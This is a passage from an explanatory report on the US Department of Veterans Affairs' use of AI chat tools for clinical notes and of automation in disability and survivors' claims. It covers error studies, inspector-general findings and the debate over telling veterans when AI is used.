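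After the January memorandum, Pete Kasperowicz, then VA's press secretary, told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only "as a support tool" and that VA staff always make the decisions about care. If so, a chat tool's output might not be a principal basis for a decision, in which case the tool would not be high-impact.

This argument would also exempt Ambient AI Scribe, since clinicians review and sign its notes too, yet VA calls the scribe high-impact. Military Times reported that VA has also given that label to the public chatbot on its website. It is hard to see why a chatbot that answers veterans' questions should need more safeguards than one that drafts their medical records.

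VA has not published a reason for the difference. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reported that VA put none of its inventory entries in the category for uses that an agency first presumes are high-impact and then decides are not.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence for the June report. They concluded that their use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions, which is close to VA's argument. But they used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, checked the output against the original material and disclosed all of this in the report. VA required clinicians to take only one of these steps, checking the output.

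VA's strongest argument is that OMB had told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* highlighted the link between the administration's push for less bureaucracy and VA's weak oversight. The inspectors accepted that the leaders' approach was consistent with part of OMB's memorandum, but pointed out that it also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk.

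VA cannot test every prompt a clinician might write, but it could test a small set of prompts for common tasks and recommend that clinicians use those. The inspectors suggested something similar, and the research they cited on errors is a good reason to do it.

### How often AI-drafted notes are wrong

VA OIG's error rates come from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues' (2025) *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations, mostly mock primary care appointments. They tried 18 set-ups with 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

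The doctors counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They counted a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was missing from the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
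| Errors | 191 (1.5%) | 1,712 (3.5%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, and omissions are harder for a reviewing clinician to notice. The two error rates look about equal as percentages because hallucinations are measured as a share of the sentences in the note and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcript, which has almost four times as many.

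About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, in which the note contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that gives the next steps for other clinicians.

The averages also hide large differences between the set-ups:

| Set-up (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 |
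| Structured prompt with more detailed instructions on style and content | 1 | 10 |
| Model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 |
| Output in a fixed format, after several revisions of the prompt | 2 | 0 |

One set-up, which asked the model to list the facts before writing the note, produced 30% of all the major hallucinations. A VA clinician could reasonably write a similar prompt and would have no easy way of knowing that it made the notes worse. The better prompts told the model, for example, to record important negative findings and always state whether the patient has drug allergies.

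Clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts produced slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note, compared with about 0.4 and 3.8 in their own experiments. The two studies may have counted errors differently, but the results do not suggest that AI-drafted notes are generally worse than human ones. The better argument for oversight is that the quality of AI-drafted notes depends heavily on the prompt, and VA does not measure that quality.

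The rates may not apply to VA. A mock appointment is short and self-contained, but a VA clinician might paste in years of records from several clinics and ask for a summary, which the study did not test. The overall averages also mix good prompts with poor ones and appear to include the 25 notes clinicians wrote. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used some of the prompts they tested, so independent replication would be useful.

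The model was also a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is very old by late 2026 standards. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same transcripts. VA GPT must already have been using a newer model by late 2025, since its training data ran to October 2023. But a better model could still leave out something important, especially if the clinician gave it incomplete records.

Other researchers have reported hallucination rates in medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of this kind. The figure VA OIG cited is at the bottom of that range. Differences in models, tasks and definitions probably account for much of the spread, so VA would have to test its own tools on its own records to learn their error rates.

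### What a veteran can find out afterwards

Suppose a veteran tells a doctor about past seizures and later reads in the record that they have never had one. The veteran can ask VA to correct the note, but VA has no searchable label showing whether AI helped write it. The doctor may not remember whether they used a chat tool, particularly if the visit was months ago. If a faulty prompt caused the mistake, VA could not find the other patients whose notes came from the same prompt.

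Because the notes have no label showing that AI was used, VA could not tell veterans which existing entries in their records AI had helped to write. With the scribe, someone is at least supposed to ask the veteran before the recording starts, so the veteran may remember that AI was involved.

At the September 2025 hearing, Worthington said that VA relied on its public inventory to explain AI when staff had no one-to-one conversation in which to explain it directly. The chat tools do not clearly fit either case, because the veteran does talk to the clinician, but the clinician may not open the tool until later.

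Mohammad Ghassemi, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, told the same hearing that care should come with something like a nutrition label, showing patients which parts came from an AI model, an academic paper or a clinician's judgement. Listing the sources for every decision would be a lot of work, but a clinical note could include a single line stating that the clinician drafted it with VA GPT and checked it. VA OIG publishes a similar statement about its own use of Copilot Chat. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported in September that the office was using the tool on inspection data.

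A label on every note that involved AI would soon mean very little, because clinicians may rewrite most of a draft or use AI only to fix the grammar. Some would also forget to add the label. A reasonable rule would be to label a note when a chat tool drafted or summarised its clinical content. Even if clinicians followed the rule only most of the time, VA could search the labelled notes when a problem came to light.

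### Recommendations and progress

John Bartrum, who then ran VHA as under secretary for health, responded to VA OIG's three recommendations on 19 May 2026 and gave April 2027 as the target date for each.

| Recommendation | Response | VA's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Review how staff use the chat tools, define permitted clinical uses and decide who is responsible for oversight | Agreed in principle | Write guidance on clinical use, with technical controls and penalties for inappropriate use |
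| Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe to the chat tools | Agreed | Write guidance requiring performance tests, impact assessments, monitoring, training and "transparency mechanisms" |
| Include AI risks in patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed | Develop training materials and update the reporting systems to track AI incidents |

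The plan for safeguards goes further than the recommendation, which was only that VA evaluate whether to adapt them. If VA carries out the plan, the chat tools will have most of the scribe's protections. But VA did not promise to label the tools high-impact, and its list of safeguards does not include a way for patients to seek remedies or appeal. VA also did not define "transparency mechanisms", which could mean a label in the medical record, a notice to patients, or documentation that only VA staff see.

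The National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team lead the group that will write the guidance. Both know the tools well but also promoted them to clinicians, so the patient safety centre's involvement is important. After the January memorandum, VA gave the centre a seat on a separate subcommittee that reviews AI and will help with the guidance. The centre has also supplied safety information to be given to staff with new generative AI tools, and it plans to add an AI category to a future version of the reporting system.

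VA does not appear to have announced completing any of the three recommendations since June. The expansion of Ambient AI Scribe that Robles reported may help indirectly, because clinicians who have it will have less reason to draft visit notes with a chat tool. They may still want a chat tool for summarising old records.

Two of the officials most closely involved have also left. Worthington announced in March that he was leaving, according to Bureaucracy Times. Kime (2026) reported in *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* that Bartrum left in July and that Lee Payne, a physician and retired Air Force major general, became acting under secretary. VA OIG addressed its recommendations to the office rather than to Bartrum personally, so Payne or a permanent successor will be responsible for meeting the April 2027 targets.

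## 2021 to 2026: automation and AI in disability claims

Clinical notes, including those drafted with a chat tool's help, often become evidence in disability claims, for which VBA uses its own software. Only 28 of the 367 entries in VA's inventory cover benefits processing, and Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reported that most of those were still in pre-deployment. But the few tools in use affect a great many claims.

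### From filing to decision letter

A veteran files a claim for one or more conditions, such as high blood pressure or a cancer. For each one, VBA has to establish whether the veteran has the condition, whether it is connected to military service, and how severe it is. The evidence can run to thousands of pages. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military and veterans, that making the decision is one of the quickest parts of the process. Gathering and reviewing the evidence takes much longer.

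| Step | Software in use | Planned, in pilot or paused |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads incoming documents | Generative AI to sort and classify documents |
| Evidence | Automated Decision Support searches records, requests examinations and summarises what it finds | An AI agent that indexes health and service records, partly to avoid unnecessary examinations |
| Toxic exposure | Pre-fills part of a memorandum | |
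| Medical examination | | A pilot that fills in examination questionnaires from medical records |
| Decision | Rating software applies fixed rules, which the employee can override | A tool that would propose a rating (paused) |
| Letter | Writes the letter for some survivors' and burial claims | |

Automated Decision Support, part of a $485 million contract with IBM, covers more than 170 of the diagnostic codes VA uses to classify disabilities. Margarita Devlin, the official performing the duties of VBA's head, gave Congress an example of how it works. VA presumes that military service caused certain illnesses in Navy veterans who served within 12 nautical miles of particular areas. The software looks up where and when the veteran served, then shows a VA employee which requirements the veteran has met.

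This saves time because the employee does not have to look everything up again, but it also means the employee may not find what the software missed. Sandra Flint, another senior VBA official, said at the same hearing that employees can find any missing information. To do that, they first have to suspect that something is missing.

VA began automating evidence-gathering for high blood pressure claims in December 2021, and VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* examined the results. Fox News reported that staff had wrongly decided more than a quarter of the 60 claims the inspectors reviewed. The software had missed relevant evidence and failed to recognise duplicates. VA replied that the system was still being tested and had never made a final decision. Since staff made those decisions, human review had also failed to catch the errors.

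VA has since improved the system, and its inspectors accepted the changes in December 2025, but some users remain unconvinced. Jason Anderson, who rated claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss." He said it let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had overlooked. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports similar complaints from VA employees, who said the tool's mistakes can delay or deny benefits. These accounts are good evidence that the tool still makes mistakes, but not of how often it does.

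### Whether Automated Decision Support is AI

Slaven told Military Times that the term "AI" "cannot be used interchangeably" with Automated Decision Support. This is literally correct, because the tool combines fixed rules with machine learning, but a veteran would be mistaken to conclude that the tool contains no AI. In March, Kasperowicz, then press secretary, had told Nextgov/FCW that VA was "using AI in several ways" to process toxic-exposure claims, and the outlet named Automated Decision Support as one of the active uses.

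The label affects oversight because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. If VA treated Automated Decision Support as plain automation, the minimum practices would not apply to it.

VA labels its toxic-exposure tool high-impact, although the tool only fills in part of a memorandum that an employee then completes. Another VA system grants benefits to some bereaved families with no employee involved, but it may fall outside the AI policy because it applies predefined rules.

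Whether a tool counts as AI probably matters much less to a veteran. Overlooking a medical record harms a claim in the same way whether the error came from a fixed rule or a trained model, and the veteran can challenge the decision by the same routes. Hillan Sosa, a lawyer for veterans, told Public Radio East (2026) that "technically some of them are AI, some of them are not".

The distinction between rules and trained models is more useful to someone who checks many claims. A faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case that meets its conditions, so a veterans' representative who finds one error can look for it in similar claims. A trained model's errors can be harder to predict.

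### The toxic-exposure form tool

The PACT Act of 2022 extended benefits to veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards, and increased paperwork for VBA. For many of these claims, staff complete a Toxic Exposure Risk Activity (TERA) memorandum describing the veteran's possible exposure. Kasperowicz told Nextgov/FCW that completing one by hand could take 30 to 60 minutes.

VA says its machine-learning tool for pre-filling the memorandum has saved 54,581 hours over more than 181,000 forms, or about 18 minutes a form. That is between 30% and 60% of the time Kasperowicz estimated for each form. The figure is plausible because an employee still has to check the tool's answers and complete the rest.

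The 98.12% accuracy rate is harder to interpret, because Military Times reported it without a definition. It could mean several things:

| What VA may have measured | What 98.12% would imply |
|---|---|
| Share of forms with no errors | About 3,400 of the 181,000 forms had at least one error |
| Share of individual answers that were right | If each form had ten pre-filled answers and errors were independent, about 31,000 forms had at least one |
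| Results of a test before deployment | No direct figure for the forms staff have used since |

The figure of ten answers per form is only an illustration, but it shows how much the definition matters. It is also unclear whether VA counted errors before or after employees checked the forms. VA could clear this up by publishing how many forms employees corrected and how many of the corrections added an exposure the tool had missed. A veteran could lose a benefit because of a missed exposure, and VA could pay a benefit it does not owe because of a wrongly included one.

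VBA's overall accuracy figures show the same effect. In April 2026, VBA reported that staff had decided 94% of individual issues correctly, but only 83.31% of whole claims. If staff had a 94% chance of getting each issue right, independently of the others, they would get every issue right in about 83% of claims with three issues.

Flint defended the issue-based rate by saying that a claim-based score "sort of masks what the real challenges are". That is a good reason for managers to use the issue-based rate. But a veteran with several conditions would learn more from the claim-based rate, which implies that about one claim in six contained an error.

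### What VA told Congress about human decisions

At a hearing on claims technology on 13 July 2026, Orifici assured a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Tom Barrett, the Republican chair, wanted policies to ensure that AI and automation "always have a human deciding in that process".

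Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that VA had enough people for this, saying it had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She also said the new tools often produced incorrect information, which made examiners feel like unpaid software testers. Robles (2026) reported in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that this criticism came from VA employees, who are well placed to see the tools' mistakes but may pay less attention when a tool works.

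Orifici's statement needs qualifying because employees have the final say but start from a decision made by software. The software they use to rate disabilities "makes rules-based decisions", according to FedScoop, and employees can override those decisions. Overrides don't always improve the result, and VA's inspectors found that a dozen had led to more than $67,000 in wrongful disability payments and medical costs.

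GAO's Thomas focused on generative AI, which VA expects to use for document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication". Thomas warned that even a system's designers may not fully understand how it produces an output, which could make errors harder to detect, and that it can be hard to establish who is accountable for a decision. Both problems could complicate an appeal for the veteran and VA staff.

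This objection applies more strongly to VA's plans than to its current software, which uses fixed rules that an auditor can read. Kasperowicz told The War Horse that VA had "paused indefinitely" one of its more ambitious ideas, a tool called Smart Ratings Recommendation that would have proposed a disability rating for an employee to review.

The Veterans of Foreign Wars also wanted a qualified employee to review everything that AI produces before VA acts on it. Orto warned in the organisation's testimony, *PACT Act Implementation*, that automated errors could spread across thousands of claims before anyone noticed. VA's inspectors had already found a similar problem in claims from the families of dead veterans.

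### Survivors' claims that software decides alone

Orifici spoke only about disability claims. When a veteran dies of a condition connected to military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents may qualify for a monthly payment called Dependency and Indemnity Compensation. VA can grant some claims for this payment without any employee taking part.

The system extracts data from documents such as the application and the death certificate, then applies predefined rules. If the claim meets all of them, the system can grant it, authorise the payment and write the letter on its own. Otherwise it passes the claim to an employee rather than refusing it.

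VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) examined grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The system used rules-based automation, which the inspectors did not describe as AI. They checked 160 grants, half of them for deaths that high blood pressure had caused or contributed to, and weighted the results to represent about 8,119 grants.

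| Defect | In the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 7,969 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation that VA's manual then required | 159 | At least 7,881 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,020 |
| Internal summary sheet listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,493 |
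| Error affected a payment | 9 | At least 189 |

Almost every decision had a defect, but the evidence supported most of the grants. Some of the defects, such as the order of items on an internal sheet, would hardly matter to a family.

The missing favourable findings are more serious because later decision-makers generally have to accept such findings. A survivor who does not know that VA has found a death was connected to service, for example, is less able to rely on that finding in a future dispute.

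The inspectors' cautious minimum estimate of improper payments was $2.7 million. Their central estimate was $6.7 million, but it rests on only nine cases and is very uncertain. Public Radio East described the $2.7 million as overpayments, but the inspectors' total also includes underpayments, such as failures to pay extra to surviving spouses who needed a caregiver. Task & Purpose described one overpayment in which the system took two days to approve $22,692 for the family of a veteran who had died of heart disease, wrongly treating the death as connected to service.

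VBA maintained that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify which document should contain them. That might excuse a short list of findings, but many of the letters just referred survivors to a generic attachment on the legal criteria. In 2025, staff in the VBA office that runs the system had agreed with the inspectors' conclusions about evidence and favourable findings.

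VA had known about part of the problem since April 2020, when a VBA analyst reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report that month without changing the system. The checklist that VBA later used to review automated decisions did not cover the full evidence list or the favourable findings, so routine checks were unlikely to catch the fault.

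Automation is not necessarily less accurate than people. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made errors in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases involving cuts to veterans' compensation, or 34%. Some of these errors were failures to give proper notice. The two reviews covered different kinds of decision and counted different errors, so the percentages cannot be used to judge which method is better. But automated errors tend to be more uniform, as with the 160 faulty evidence lists. VA can correct them all by changing one rule, but until it does, every new decision may repeat them.

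VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) examined 150 automated burial benefits claims after VA was slow to update its rules. According to MeriTalk, the inspectors estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 claims, or 83%, contained an error.

The PACT Act required VA to explain how its modernisation plan would incorporate several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA's plan did not disclose that software was already granting some survivors' claims from start to finish. VA's lawyers had advised in 2022 that the principles were aspirational and did not prevent VA from paying certain survivors' benefits automatically. That is a reasonable reading of "should", but it does not explain why VA left the practice out of the plan.

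VA OIG closed two of its three recommendations on 8 July 2026, after VBA revised its checklist and consulted VA's lawyers about the plan. The third, to correct the automated decisions and letters, remained open. VBA was moving to a new system and had set a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the corrections.

### What the decision letter has to say

The main law on decision letters, section 5104 of title 38 of the US Code, applies to disability and survivors' claims alike. According to VA OIG, the notice must:

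- identify the issues VA decided
- summarise the evidence it considered and the laws that apply
- list any findings in the claimant's favour
- explain which requirements the claimant did not meet, if VA denied the claim
- explain how to obtain the evidence
- where relevant, give the criteria for granting the claim or for the next higher level of compensation

The list does not include the tools VA used, so a letter can comply with the law without mentioning that Automated Decision Support found the evidence or, for a survivor, that no person read the claim. The inspectors criticised VA for not making this clear to Congress but did not treat its omission from survivors' letters as a defect.

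The same gap would exist if an employee used a chat tool to write the reasons for a decision. At a hearing in April 2026, Representative Maxine Dexter submitted a claim document that she said cited Google on whether a veteran could work and then quoted text that appeared to be AI-generated. The text's appearance does not prove that AI wrote it, but even if AI did, section 5104 would not have required VA to say so.

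Veterans can still use the letter to spot evidence that VA missed, but only if its evidence summary is complete. In the automated survivors' claims, the summary was usually incomplete, so families could not rely on it to find missed evidence where they most needed to.

A veteran can also ask VA for a copy of the claims file, which is the best place to look for signs of the software because Automated Decision Support compiles a summary sheet for the employee who decides the claim. If VA has kept the sheet in the file, the veteran could compare it with the original records. A TERA memorandum in the file would show what VA concluded about toxic exposure, but not necessarily which answers the tool filled in.

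The file is therefore an uncertain substitute for notice, because the veteran has to request it, recognise an unfamiliar document among what may be thousands of pages, and understand that software produced it. Section 5104 gives veterans a way to obtain the evidence behind a decision, but it does not require VA to record which tool found each item. VA could solve much of this by adding one sentence to the letter saying that software helped gather the evidence and that the file contains the software's summary.

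### Why claims became faster

On 15 April 2026 Devlin told the House Veterans' Affairs Committee that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81. Automation has probably contributed to the drop. Automated Decision Support works on evidence gathering, the stage where 80% of VBA's 600,000 pending claims were waiting in July. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reported that Devlin also credited automated tools with helping VBA complete a record three million claims in fiscal year 2025.

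But VA has also given other explanations. When Kasperowicz told Nextgov/FCW that the backlog of disability claims had fallen by 61% in a year, he credited staff overtime and management's focus on the workload. VBA had also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and many of them would have become faster with experience. In 2025 VA raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month, although it did not require overtime every month.

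As a rough illustration, if 10,000 processors each worked 25 hours of overtime in a month, they would add 250,000 hours, more than four times what the toxic-exposure tool has saved since VA deployed it. Automated Decision Support covers far more work and may have saved much more time, but its contribution can't be determined from the fall from 141 to 81 days alone. VA could estimate it by comparing processing times for conditions the tool covers with those for similar conditions it doesn't cover.

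Whether faster decisions have reduced accuracy is also disputed. In *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, Katz (2026) linked the push for speed to denials, inaccurate decisions and prolonged appeals. VA's own figures show no recent decline in accuracy. MeriTalk reported that VA's 12-month accuracy rate was 94.02% in April 2026, the highest in two years. That was below VA's 98% target and the rate of about 97% in spring 2022, before many of the new staff arrived.

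VA bases its accuracy rate on reviews by its own specialists, who check three to five claims from each rater every month. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, compared this to "police officers investigating themselves" and preferred to look at how many decisions are overturned or sent back on appeal. Devlin said the share of decisions veterans appeal had stayed around 11%. The steady rate is mildly reassuring, but veterans can appeal only the errors they notice, and some appeals of recent decisions will take a long time to resolve.

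## July to December 2026: the argument over what veterans should be told

None of the veterans' organisations that Military Times interviewed in the summer of 2026 asked VA to stop using AI. Disabled American Veterans (DAV) wanted VA to notify veterans about it, while the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW) was more concerned with checking the software. VA pointed to the safeguards it already had.

### What each side wants

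Retzer, DAV's legislative director, told Military Times that veterans should expect clear notification when VA uses AI in decisions about their care or benefits, and that AI "must never diminish due process". Veterans can hardly contest AI's part in a decision if they do not know it was used. Retzer welcomed the inventory but wanted more detail on how the tools perform after deployment and what happens when one goes wrong.

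DAV needs to define more clearly which uses of AI its request covers. A rule about "decisions" might not cover a chat tool that drafts a clinical note, and VA already says its staff make every decision about care. Retzer also mentioned the documentation behind decisions, so DAV probably wants notice when AI is used for either.

Macinkowicz of the VFW told Military Times that "AI needs to be a tool, not an employee". He wanted a person to review its output and VA to keep checking its accuracy. These checks would protect veterans who never read a notice. They could also catch faults that no individual can see, such as a model that works less well for women.

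Two bioethicists, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London, make a similar case about health care in general. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that patients rarely read or understand the forms they sign at a clinic. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports their view that hospitals should first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then work out which choices to put to patients. That is the right order, but hospitals should still take the second step.

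VA answers that its AI inventory is public, that staff control decisions, and that patients can ask the provider to turn off Ambient AI Scribe at any point in the visit. It also says that every high-impact tool needs an impact assessment and a plan for reducing risks before staff use it. This requirement answers the VFW better than it answers DAV, because veterans do not normally see those documents.

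VA had acknowledged the lack of notice two and a half years earlier. At a House hearing in January 2024, Matt Rosendale, a Montana Republican, asked whether VA had a consistent disclosure process for AI that veterans signed off on. Gil Alterovitz, director of VA's National AI Institute, confirmed that it did not, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA should establish an AI disclosure process, Republican lawmaker says* (2024). Stephania Griffin, VHA's privacy officer, added that "there's not a specific notice" when VA feeds veterans' data into an AI algorithm. FedScoop reported that lawmakers at the hearing recommended telling patients when VA uses AI to analyse sensitive information. VA now asks patients about the note-taker, but it does not appear to have announced a consistent process for its other tools.

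The veterans who welcomed AI did so because they were unhappy with VA's existing records. Cooper, the retired nurse, said she was "happy to allow a robot to do their job" if doctors could not document veterans' concerns. Faulk, the former VA physician, hoped AI would "make life more livable for the clinician". Neither argued against telling veterans when AI is used, and a veteran who prefers AI-drafted notes also has a reason to want to know which notes AI drafted.

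Military Times reported that even veterans who support AI want to understand when it is involved in their care. But the only person it quoted on this point was King, who did not intend to let clinicians use the note-taker. National surveys provide stronger evidence that supporters of AI also want to be told when it is used.

### What patients say they want

Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in late June, just before the Military Times report. In the survey, 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said no provider had, and 46% were not sure. Uncertainty about AI in care is therefore not limited to VA patients.

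In the same survey, 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about AI in their care. Support for notice varied with the task:

| What the AI does | Provider should tell patients | No need to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Makes a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explains lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Takes notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
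| Orders prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Schedules an appointment | 56% | 33% |

Saying yes in a survey takes little effort, so these figures probably overstate how many patients would read a notice about scheduling software. But the result for note-taking supports VA's decision to ask patients about Ambient AI Scribe. Patients would probably care nearly as much about a note that a clinician drafts with a chat tool after the visit.

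Only 22% of respondents who knew about AI in their care said they understood extremely or very well how their provider had used it. A nurse had asked Williams about the note-taker, but he did not know what it would do. An October 2026 article, *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, recommends telling patients what the AI is doing and which decisions it can influence, not just that a clinic uses AI.

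Platt, Nong and colleagues had asked 2,021 US adults a similar question in the summer of 2023, for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024). About 63% said it was "very true" that notice of AI in their care was important to them, and fewer than 5% said it was not at all true. The wording differed from Pew's, so the two results do not show whether demand for notice has grown.

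Neither survey reported results for veterans separately. VA's patients are older than the general public and mostly men. Older people tend to want notice more, and men tend to want it less. In the Pew Research Center's breakdown, 76% of people aged 65 and over thought notice was highly important, compared with 68% of men. Platt and colleagues found a much larger gap between age groups than between the sexes. Veterans therefore probably want notice about as much as other Americans do. They may also have another reason to want it, since a mistake in a VA clinical note can later affect a disability claim.

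There is little direct evidence from veterans about what VA should tell them. A national survey of 858 veterans, *What Matters Most to Veterans When Deciding to Use Technology for Health*, covered their own choice of health technology, and VA's survey of 75 veterans covered only the note-taker. VA could fill this gap cheaply by sending patients a short questionnaire like the one used for *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care*, which researchers emailed in October 2025 to 1,000 VA primary care clinicians picked at random from a VA database.

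Patients express more varied views when researchers talk with them at length. One patient interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of the doctor's software, "It’s his tool, he doesn’t need to tell me." Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus group study, wanted to hear about AI before the appointment so they had time to think about it.

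Patients may also care more about being told when AI is used than about being able to refuse it. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed only about 20 members of patient advisory councils, nearly all white and most with degrees, at nine hospital sites in one health network. On a five-point scale, their support averaged 4.48 for informing all patients about AI but 3.33, close to neutral, for letting patients opt out. In a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, however, most respondents thought patients should be able to refuse AI.

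### Whether telling patients does harm

Hospitals have some reason to fear that telling patients about AI will put them off. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reported that 42% of Americans in a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested the effect of disclosure in a randomised experiment. They showed 1,455 members of Duke University Health System's patient advisory committee imaginary replies to patients' messages about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. A doctor had written some replies and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had written others. Each reply was labelled as written by a person, labelled as written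 by AI, or left unlabelled. The researchers deliberately made some labels false to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

Participants preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 points compared with a label naming a human author. Even with the AI label, 78% of participants were satisfied, compared with 81% with no label. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label mattered more for the possible cancer than for the refill.

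The label had a similar effect whoever wrote the reply, so the two results can be combined. An AI-written reply labeled as such would score about 0.21 points higher than a doctor's reply with no label. In this experiment, the label lowered scores by less than a third of the amount that the better text raised them.

The result is encouraging for VA but does not apply directly to veterans. Most of the participants were women, and four in five of those who reported their education had a degree. They judged messages to imaginary patients, in 2023. The researchers measured satisfaction, not whether patients kept trusting their doctor or followed the advice. A veteran whose claim VA has just denied might react much more strongly on learning that software gathered the evidence, and none of these studies tested that.

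Patients could suffer a more serious harm if they refuse a tool that improves their care. By VA's figures, doctors using AI find adenomas in about four more of every hundred colonoscopies. If 100 of every 1,000 patients refused the device after hearing about it, doctors would miss adenomas in about four more patients. This is a better argument against asking permission for every tool than against telling patients about the tools, although some patients would refuse even if they were only told.

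Hatherley (2024) goes further in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, arguing that clinicians have no duty to tell patients they use these systems. He considers four arguments for such a duty, based on risk, patients' rights, autonomy and whether the information is material to a patient's choice, and finds none convincing. He also warns that mandatory disclosure could help people avoid accountability when they misuse a system.

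This could easily happen at VA. If a note carried a warning about AI errors, a hospital might argue that the veteran should have spotted the mistake. VA could reduce that risk by naming the clinician who remains responsible for the note. But if VA says nothing, the veteran may not learn that software contributed to the error, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

### Which tools deserve a notice

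In the focus group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians feared that mandatory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to their own administrative work. A bioinformatician in the study asked whether surgeons would then need permission for each type of suture. The comparison is fair for many of VA's 138 deployed uses, which include tools most patients would have little reason to care about, but less so for software that writes part of a patient's permanent record.

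In a 2025 article in JAMA, a medical journal, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and two colleagues proposed a way to decide what hospitals should tell patients about AI tools. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) describes the framework as a guide to tools that people oversee. Hospitals would ask how likely a tool is to cause physical harm, allowing for the errors that staff will catch, and whether patients could do anything useful with the information. If both the risk and the patient's ability to act are high, the hospital would ask for consent. If only one is high, it would notify the patient. If both are low, it would not have to do either, but it should still be open about its use of AI in general.

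Under the framework, VA would probably not have to notify patients individually about the colonoscopy device, because a doctor examines whatever it flags and the patient cannot check its work. VA would have to do more about the chat tools than it does now. Mello and colleagues recommend telling people about AI-written clinical summaries because readers who know AI wrote them may look for errors and omissions. To apply the framework to disability claims, VA would need to replace physical harm with something like loss of income. Veterans notified about the claims software can act on that notice by comparing its summary with their records.

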